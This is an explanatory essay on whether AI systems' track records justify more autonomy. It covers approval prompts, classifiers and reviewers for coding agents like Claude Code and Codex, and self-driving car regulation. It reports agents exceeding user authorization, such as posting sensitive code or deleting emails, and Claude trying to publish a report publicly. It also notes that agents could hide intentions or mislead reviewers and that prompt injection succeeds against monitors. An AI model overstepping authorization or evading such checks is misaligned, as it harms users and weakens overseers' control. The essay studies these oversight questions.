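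Feynman's argument also has a statistical answer. With one bullet in six chambers and a spin before every shot, the chance of surviving 24 shots is (5/6)^24, or about 1.3%. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle before the Challenger disaster, which was decent evidence that the risk per flight was below one in six. But even a terrible risk of one in ten would produce a run that long about 8% of the time. Software can be tried many more times. By the rule of three, if a coding agent has run 3 million varied commands without destroying anything, its rate of such accidents is probably below one in a million, provided someone would have noticed them.

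Before Challenger, however, NASA's record was clean only in the sense that it had not lost a shuttle. From February 1984, more than half of the missions had damage to the seals between booster segments. A long record without accidents is reassuring when it includes few near misses, but NASA's record was short and included many near misses.

If standards erode as this view claims, thresholds will loosen or checks will be reduced during a long period without trouble. That claim would be wrong about the shoe shop if the 2% limit and the audit sample of 1,000 were unchanged after two trouble-free years. It would also be wrong if the finance director brought back clerk approval in a month when errors reached 4.2%, even though no customer had complained and the clerks were busy. If the shop did drop a check, an outside auditor could keep applying it to a sample of refunds. If the auditor found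 no more errors than before, that would be evidence against erosion.

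## The view that the dispute is about authority, not reliability

Suppose the outside auditor finds no extra errors at the shoe shop, and the 2% limit has never moved. A customer wrongly denied a refund by the software could accept both facts and still object. The customer could ask who decided that a program could turn customers down, who will answer for the mistake, and whether anyone asked customers beforehand. Knowing the error rate wouldn't answer these questions, because it only measures how often the software fails.

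On this view, many disputes over autonomy are about authority, so better performance data will not settle them. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) states, "Confidence cannot substitute for authority." However sure a model is of its answer, the decision may still belong to someone else.

### Being right and being in charge

The argument is older than AI agents. In a 2006 debate in the online journal Cato Unbound about whether people who understand economics should get more votes, the philosopher David Estlund described an "expert/boss fallacy," the mistake of going straight from "I know best" to "I should rule." His response was, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He suggested that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including those whose own views are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise.

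In another Cato Unbound post (2006), Estlund clarified that bosses can be legitimate but need a better reason than knowing best. His opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is at least a better reason than "because there are more of us."

Estlund's test lets track records count for more than his slogan suggests. He was writing about political decisions, which usually involve moral judgment. Reasonable people who disagree about morality could still accept an independent count of a car's crashes. A good record might therefore justify letting the car decide when to brake, but it would do much less to justify letting software decide which jokes are hateful.

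Seth Lazar, another philosopher, has applied this kind of argument to the software that mediates between people online, such as search engines and recommendation systems. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, holds that justifying power over other people requires asking how it is used and who has the right to it, as well as weighing its costs against its benefits. If one person governs three others well but they can't hold that person to account, that person could still start governing them badly, and they have no say in what counts as governing well. Lazar's example is the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. He thinks the board's decisions are often justified and its procedures impeccable, but that it lacks authority because Facebook created it unilaterally, and authority has to come from the community subject to the power. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority,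 and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, also argues that the powerful owe people explanations, because people must be able to tell whether they are being governed properly.

This argument has much less force where no one governs anyone else. A developer who lets an agent act freely on a hobby project needs no one's permission, and Lazar accepts that the questions of how and by whom are trivial when people act within their own domain. Those questions become serious once the project holds other people's data.

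### Permission as a choice

Feng and colleagues support their claim that autonomy is a design choice with a thought experiment. They imagine asking an agent with a fixed model and fixed tools to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. A developer could have the agent suggest search terms while the user does the research, or have it write the whole report while the user can only watch or switch it off. The agent's capability is the same in both cases, so capability can't have determined its autonomy. The developer chose the level, and others can ask the developer for reasons. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's autonomy.

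The example shows that an agent's capability doesn't determine what it should be allowed to do, but capability is still relevant. The paper's proposed test of autonomy depends heavily on it. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone gets the highest autonomy level. The test therefore measures how little help an agent needs, and people would still have to decide how much freedom it should have.

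Feng and colleagues also recognize that formal approval may change very little. They note that an agent that can make money by itself after one click from its user poses similar risks to one that needs no click.

Zheng and colleagues, who built a framework for ExxonMobil, also argue that no agent, however capable, should have more autonomy than its organization is prepared to answer for. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest of the framework's five levels of permission, the developers have to redesign the system.

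Accountability matters more at higher levels because the nature of a failure changes.

| What the person does | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|
| Calls the agent for one task | An error that the same person can correct |
| Asks for advice and then acts | Bad advice that may spoil a human decision |
| Supervises while the agent acts | An unwanted action that supervision can limit |
| Sets goals and limits beforehand | A mistake in the design |
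| Sets policy and delegates the decisions | A failure of governance |

In the bottom row of the table, no employee approved the particular action, so the organization has to answer for delegating it. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at the first three levels.

Zheng and colleagues' rule gives a company a reason to restrict an agent with an excellent record, but the company decides how much accountability to accept. It may accept a great deal if most of the harm would fall on people outside it, and the rule gives those people no say. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) is stricter. It requires authority to answer to people who can be wronged by its failures and can hold it to account, and it accepts no aggregate metric as a substitute for them. Zheng and colleagues also allow permission to rise as "operational confidence grows," so in practice permission still depends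 heavily on the agent's record.

Accountability is also harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. It borrows a term from research on organizations, "zone of indifference", meaning the range of instructions that someone follows without scrutiny. If each agent in a chain has a wide zone of indifference, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain without any of them questioning it. The paper recommends stricter limits on irreversible steps, such as deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

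### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and reject full autonomy. They rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. They examine how giving up human control affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness. Some benefits grow, such as efficiency and help for users, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy.

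Their most specific argument concerns the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own code. At lower levels, developers control what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create security breaches that no developer foresaw, or override human control. Mitchell and colleagues see these dangers but "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, and think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

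They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realized there was no attack. The case shows that a human check can be enormously valuable, but one case can't show how often people catch errors or add them. Feng and colleagues point out that users can make the result worse when they intervene in material too complex for them to follow.

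The proposal also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues' highest level is an agent that creates and executes new code, which ordinary coding agents do even when a developer approves every command. Elsewhere they narrow this to code "beyond predefined constraints," which might exempt an agent confined to a sealed test environment. Their ranking mostly describes what an agent can do, so it blurs the distinction between ability and permission that the authority view relies on. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight, so the shoe shop's refund software would not qualify even if it paid many refunds unsupervised.

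Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit on their position because they think some of the reasons for it will never expire. But their paper and the one by Mitchell and colleagues both argue mainly from risk. If developers could show that the risk was very low, much of Mitchell and colleagues' case would weaken, because it rests on reliability. Their claim that people should always be able to say "no" to a system would survive.

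### The people whom a refusal harms

Critics of the authority view point out that refusing a safer machine also harms people. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports on an open letter by doctors Jonathan Slotkin and Eric Topol, initially joined by 18 other clinicians, urging governments to clear the way for self-driving cars. They cited a study of 56.7 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had on the same streets. Waymo employees wrote the study. The letter asks for standardized federal reporting so that people can compare companies.

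If the figure is right, Waymo's cars would have 15 such crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have in the same amount of driving. A city that keeps the cars out while it consults its residents is therefore making a choice that leads to casualties, at least to the extent that robotaxis would replace human driving. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin notes that driving kills more than 100 people a day and says, "If this was a disease, we would have declared war."

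Defenders of the authority view can reply that these numbers show what a city loses by delaying, but not who should weigh that loss. In September 2026, San Diego's city council voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide if and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transportation officials were still asking for more control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

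Some objections also have nothing to do with crashes. In Minneapolis, a proposed ordinance would have put human "safety monitors" in driverless cars and paid them at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), from a local politics podcast, quoted a warning that thousands of rideshare drivers could start losing income. Even a perfect crash record would not have addressed that concern. The council passed the ordinance 7–6, but the mayor vetoed it the next day and the veto held. A critic could fairly respond that a safety rule is a poor way to protect jobs, especially if it keeps safer cars off the road.

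Opponents of robotaxis also dispute which options should be considered. Hatlestad (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that climate advocates in San Diego want safer streets and better transit instead. But a city could pursue both while allowing robotaxis, and new transit lines take years to build, so these alternatives don't remove the downside of waiting.

Lazar's theory suggests a compromise. He allows that a grave and urgent threat can justify unaccountable power in rare cases. In other cases, if people can get the benefit and keep a say without an unreasonable burden, nobody needs to override their objections. A city could let the cars run in a few districts while it holds hearings. Two months might be a reasonable delay to give residents a say, but ten years would amount to a refusal, which the city should have to justify.

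### Handing authority over

Critics also observe that people willingly give authority to systems they find reliable. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes delegation, in which people give agents the authority to carry out tasks, as an increasingly prominent way of using them. Experienced users of Claude Code often turn off its approval requests, and Lazar doubts that people will give up the online systems he criticizes. He also cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that people have reason to obey the law insofar as doing so reliably improves on their own judgment. On that account, reliability is part of what makes an authority legitimate.

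Governments also do this. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that the US Congress regularly gives power to agencies that know more than it does, but attaches conditions. Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency has to consult the people affected and give its true reasons. Courts can check whether the agency considered the evidence, even if they can't judge the technical answer.

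Caputo calls the comparison preliminary, and he is writing about using AI to govern AI. Still, the comparison shows that an overseer can hold an expert to account without matching the expert's knowledge. It also supports one reply to the critics, which is that people can delegate only authority they already have. A developer may let an agent delete the developer's own files, but not customers' records, because the customers haven't agreed to that. An agent's reliability is a good reason to delegate authority to it, but only for someone who has that authority.

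The authority view would be wrong about a field if people there still had no say but stopped asking for one once the AI's performance improved.

### Four questions

People who trust track records, people who expect standards to slip, and people who care most about authority could agree on every figure about a system and still disagree about four questions. One field provides a test of each question.

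1. Was human approval doing real work? If people were accepting nearly everything without reading it, a good record is a strong argument for dropping the approvals. Those who expect erosion would ask whether the approvals had once worked and could work again. Those who stress authority would add that an approval can show who is responsible even if it rarely catches an error. Coding agents are the test, because developers have moved from approving individual commands to letting software check them.

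2. Does a good average settle specific failures? A self-driving car could injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still keep entering construction zones. Someone who trusts track records may see a fault to fix within a successful program, while someone worried about erosion may see a warning that the average hides. Self-driving cars are the test, since regulators have restricted them despite strong overall crash figures.

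3. Does a good average settle wrongs to individuals? If software wrongly removes someone's post, its low error rate is no remedy for that person, who may want an explanation and an appeal. The answer matters most to people who stress authority. Content moderation is the test, because platforms make these decisions in enormous numbers.

4. Does a good average settle responsibility? A program that rarely fails can still cause a loss that somebody has to bear, and its record doesn't say who. Trading is the test, because people there have to answer for orders that nobody approved one by one.

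## Coding agents and the move away from approval prompts

Claude Code's old approval prompts gave a developer a veto over nearly everything the agent did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of deployed agents, recorded that Claude Code even needed permission to read files outside the folder it started in. The prompts allowed close supervision, but whether they produced real oversight depends on how developers used the veto.

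Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and by August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Good oversight of a mostly harmless agent would also produce a high approval rate, so these figures alone don't show that oversight was poor. If 5 in every 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a reviewer who caught all five and accepted the rest would approve 99.5%.

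A more informative figure is the 39% of Claude Code's plans that users reject when asked for approval. This suggests that people read plans and skim commands, although a developer may reject a plan simply because another approach seems better. Finding out whether people caught dangerous commands required planting some and counting how many they caught, which Anthropic did before it changed the default in August.

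### Users who stopped answering

By then, many developers had found ways around the prompts. The simplest was a setting called "dangerously skip permissions," which turned off every request. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Other users wrote standing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules covered any command that starts the programming language Python. Those rules are broader than they look, because a Python program can do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger.

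Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python." *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a more careful approach at the self-driving company Nuro, where engineer Kai Zhou built a tool in which a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

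In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, experienced users approved everything automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step beforehand to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

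The reasons for the interruptions only partly support that reading. According to The Decoder's press report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, users commonly interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of the reasons it lists concern getting the work done, and few concern preventing harm. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. An interruption can also come too late, because a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it.

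People were also less involved where the work was harder. Among developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. This is partly because approving several hundred steps is impractical. Anthropic used the study to argue that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic would benefit commercially if regulators agreed, but its users' behavior supports the argument, since a large share of them would realistically have had no check at all without a classifier.

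### A classifier in the developer's place

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for Team customers on March 24, 2026, opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10, and made it the default about a month later. In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches," which are separate lines of work within a coding project. The agent first lists the branches, which needs no check because reading changes nothing. Edits to files inside the project also go through, since the developer can review and undo them later. But when the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server, the command goes to the classifier.

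The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could have hidden instructions in them. A quick first pass clears most commands, and a slower second pass reasons about the ones the first pass flagged. In this case the classifier should block the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion would be hard to undo, and the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

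The agent then receives the refusal and the reason for it, and has to find a safer method or ask the developer. Repeated refusals return control to the developer, but if the agent is running without an interface for asking anyone, the program shuts down instead.

The second pass makes auto mode less annoying but less strict. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true share with the second pass could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

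In March, Anthropic presented auto mode as an improvement for people who had turned their prompts off, but acknowledged that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully. By August the company was comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, a higher standard than no checks but a lower one than a careful reviewer. The classifier had also improved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with invented cases of harmful behavior, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

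| Test of auto mode | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, March | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside, March | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester trial | 11% |

In an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate than any of these. The rates differ because the tests contain different actions, so none of them is the general miss rate for a developer's ordinary work.

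### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can work freely but can't reach the network or change files elsewhere. By default, Codex asks for approval only when it needs to act outside the sandbox. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a second AI agent instead of a person.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, a person would have faced 720 requests instead of three.

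This change gives coding agents more autonomy in the sense that matters for oversight, because 713 actions that would have waited for a person now run without one. The sandbox boundary has not moved, which is why OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the change as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant."

The sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. An agent that misreads its instructions still can't send data over a network it can't reach. The weakness is that the reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox, where a project's own files may be. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unseen, or write a request that looks harmless. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, but Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance because users have to configure it for each new capability.

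The two reviewers also work from different information. The one in Codex gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its earlier commands, which Claude Code's classifier does not. This extra context can help establish, for example, whether the agent made up the name of a job it is trying to cancel. But it can also contain misleading text, and OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach.

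Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But when the testers turned off Claude Code's permission checks, attacks on the Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models were resisting nearly every attack without the checks, so the test can hardly show what the classifier adds. The ten attempts at each scenario are also not independent, and if only the 72 scenarios are counted, the rule of three allows a success rate as high as about 4% on new ones. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

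### Planting a dangerous command

Mitchell and colleagues proposed testing overseers by planting known errors in an agent's work. Anthropic ran a similar trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester accepted it. None of the dangerous commands actually ran. Auto mode also judged the same commands.

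Anthropic reported that the testers blocked 143 of the commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed. Both therefore blocked the same 137 commands (937 − 800), and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
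| **Tester allowed** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers caught 13.6% and auto mode caught 89%. A stricter system that required both to approve a command before it ran would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is only six more than auto mode caught alone, and the system would have brought back every approval prompt.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if people and the classifier failed independently. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people as well, which makes a person a weaker backup than the 13.6% figure suggests.

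Even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. Fatigue could explain the drop, though part of it may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly would reach 50 prompts sooner. Asking less often might help somewhat, but with an early block rate that low, the trial gives no reason to think it would bring typical users anywhere near the classifier's performance.

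The trial's main weakness is that the testers were working in an artificial environment and had little to lose. A developer whose own customer records were at risk might read the prompts more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make them more attentive. Real users also habitually bypass prompts, so they are probably not dramatically more careful. Whether the typical user is the right standard is a separate dispute.

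### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something the user hadn't explicitly requested that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live company database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

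These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions of each kind its system flagged. If the system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions per 10,000 would be harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. If the system flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much safer.

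Users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches from auto mode to checking each action by hand when a session touches the company's live systems. Anthropic recommends the same for such high-stakes changes. If many users do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions, even if careful review prevents some.

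The tester trial doesn't have these problems, because people and auto mode judged identical commands. The flagged sessions avoid the trial's artificial setting. Since the two comparisons have different weaknesses and both favor auto mode by a wide margin, they are good evidence that the classifier is safer than the way most people were using prompts. They are much weaker evidence about developers who read each command.

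### Sign-off on bigger decisions

One response to the failure of command-by-command approval is to have people review fewer, larger things, such as the agent's plan or its finished work. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging. But Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial suggesting that people can lose influence over large decisions too. In the trial, 50 professional analysts were asked to carry out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The agent was randomly assigned an option to favor, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time.

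Because the assignment was random, the merits of the favored option can't easily explain such a high figure. The analysts may have behaved sensibly, since these questions often have more than one reasonable answer, and following advice on them is less serious than approving a destructive command. But a company that treats an analyst's signature as an independent judgment would often be recording the agent's preference instead.

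### What counts as authorized

The customers in Vorwerck's account don't want prompts back for routine commands, though companies pick satisfied customers for their own blogs. They still disagree with some of the standard settings, and their adjustments concern questions that approval prompts used to settle crudely. A click used to authorize a particular command, but now permission has to come from something the person said earlier, which is often imprecise.

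In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but treated something the developer had said as permission. For example, a developer who tells an agent to "clean up the PR," a proposed change to shared code, hasn't clearly authorized it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no correction whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

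*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how often agents exceed what they have been asked to do. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but in the process it posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

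The study ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. The rate was nearly the same, 19.1%, in runs where agents completed the task.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. That overstates the rate for everyday work, which would include many easier tasks, because they built theirs around situations known to cause the problem. They also deliberately left the forbidden action possible, with no permission system to block it, so the figure measures what agents attempt before a sandbox or classifier stops them. It could also be too low for these tasks, because the researchers counted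 only the kinds of overstepping they had specified in advance.

The comparison between harmful and harmless overstepping matters most for the dispute about authority. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when doing so caused direct harm and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user named Emily who asks which emails she could delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some promotions. She lost nothing important, but she hadn't left that decision to the agent. A safety system designed to stop destructive or irreversible actions might let many such cases through, and a record that counted only harm would omit them.

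Agents overstepped their authority in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of runs in which they did not. This difference may overstate the benefit of keeping some prompts, because the simulated user always refused requests to exceed the agent's authority. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, so they would presumably refuse far fewer of these requests. The agents also chose when to ask, so they may have asked mainly when the limits were easier to recognize.

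Even so, a rare question about a real choice may get more attention than the hundredth request to run a command. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupted it. When Claude Code stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while 11% of cases were requests for approval of an action.

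### What nobody should approve automatically

Under the old system, a user could approve anything. Auto mode created a category of actions that the classifier is meant never to approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Anthropic calls these hard denies. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An incident at Anthropic shows why the rule exists. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

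Codex can also block an action after its user has approved it. According to OpenAI, a user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt, but the request returns to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This makes sense for an employee who wants to send out the employer's data, which isn't the employee's to give away. It is harder to justify for a hobbyist working alone, who may be the only person at risk. Both products let users or organizations adjust the rules, so part of the dispute shifts to who can change them.

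Companies have also set further limits themselves. Engineers at Nuro block certain deletion commands. Evan Magnussen, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Kai Zhou at Nuro lets auto mode handle all his coding, but he reads each review Claude Code writes of a colleague's work before it goes out. An email is rarely as destructive as deleting a database, but both men wanted a person to approve actions that others would take as coming from them, and that reason would still apply if auto mode had a lower miss rate.

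### Who sets the default

In August, Anthropic notified people on the Pro, Max and Team plans who had never chosen a setting, and began their new sessions in auto mode. People who had already chosen another setting kept it. Auto mode remained optional at first for large companies on the Enterprise plan, so their administrators had time to review the change. Individual developers had less time to consider it, though they also had fewer other people to protect.

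Individual users in a company may not have the final choice of mode, because administrators can set the starting mode for everyone or disable auto mode altogether. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists six questions for organizations adopting the tool, starting with which mode each group of users starts in and who may change it, and ending with who is accountable when an agent acts. The handbook also warns that an instruction written in a project's files is only a preference. Users can undo every kind of control except a policy that administrators manage centrally.

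Anthropic chose the default, ran or commissioned most of the tests that justified it, and sells the product. In September it proposed that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes such figures for the company's own systems and a promise to let outside evaluators monitor them. That could make Anthropic's account of its internal oversight easier to trust, but it wouldn't give customers a say in the default their own copies of Claude Code start with.

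Approval decisions have shifted away from developers much more than responsibility has. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman told Vorwerck, explaining why he checks his riskiest work by hand. He knows the settings well and changes them to suit the job. By the same reasoning, a developer who has never opened the settings would be responsible for commands that a classifier approved under a default Anthropic chose.

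## Self-driving cars and the freeway restrictions

Anthropic could change Claude Code's default just by announcing it, but a company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs the state's permission at each stage: testing with a safety driver (an employee who can take the wheel), testing without one, and commercial service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars are fit for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

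Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has passed every stage. In November, Fortune reported that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, mainly because they kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed.

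### Counting takeovers

When every self-driving car still had a safety driver, people argued about disengagements, which are the times when the software gives up control or the driver takes over for safety. California required each company to report its disengagements during testing once a year, and journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement. In 2020, Waymo reported one for about every 30,000 miles, and Cruise, a self-driving company owned by General Motors, reported a similar rate of one for about every 28,500. In 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits but not Waymo's.

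The disengagement measure had obvious faults. A nervous test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, so a company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer. Drivers also take over less often on quiet suburban streets than in downtown San Francisco. Each company decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. And because the reports covered only testing, they excluded the miles a company drove in commercial service with public passengers. The dispute over disengagements faded unresolved, because the cars that people worried about no longer had a driver to take over.

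### Fire engines and the end of Cruise

In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department objected. It had recorded more than 50 occasions that year when a robotaxi got in its way. In January, firefighters had smashed the window of a Cruise car to keep it from driving over their hoses.

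Cruise could reply that it had reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. The fire department could accept that figure and still object, because a collision count leaves out cars that freeze in front of fire engines.

On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, which is sensible after most crashes, but the woman was underneath and the car dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video Cruise first showed officials ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

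Better crash figures could not have ended the dispute about Cruise's candor, since the company supplied the figures. Until someone else can check a company's data, people have only as much reason to believe its averages as they have to trust the company.

The fire department's complaint eventually led to a rule. Under regulations announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can close an area to self-driving cars, and companies have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it. Companies must also respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Firefighters and robotaxi companies can still argue about whether a particular car moved fast enough, but they now have a specific time limit to judge it by.

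### School buses, floods and tickets

As Waymo expanded, new disputes arose over basic traffic rules. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 cases in late 2025 in which a Waymo passed a stopped school bus. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A test that checked only whether the cars recognized school buses might have missed this fault.

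In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. California's 2026 rules let officers send the company a notice instead.

In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall, this time over flooding. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might be unable to cross on faster roads. A robotaxi recall usually means new software or a limit on where the car drives, so the fleet doesn't have to return to a garage.

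A car can fail in these ways and still have an excellent crash record. It can pass stopped school buses many times without hitting a child, but parents will still want it to stop, because the outcome depends partly on whether a child happens to be crossing.

### Into the construction zones

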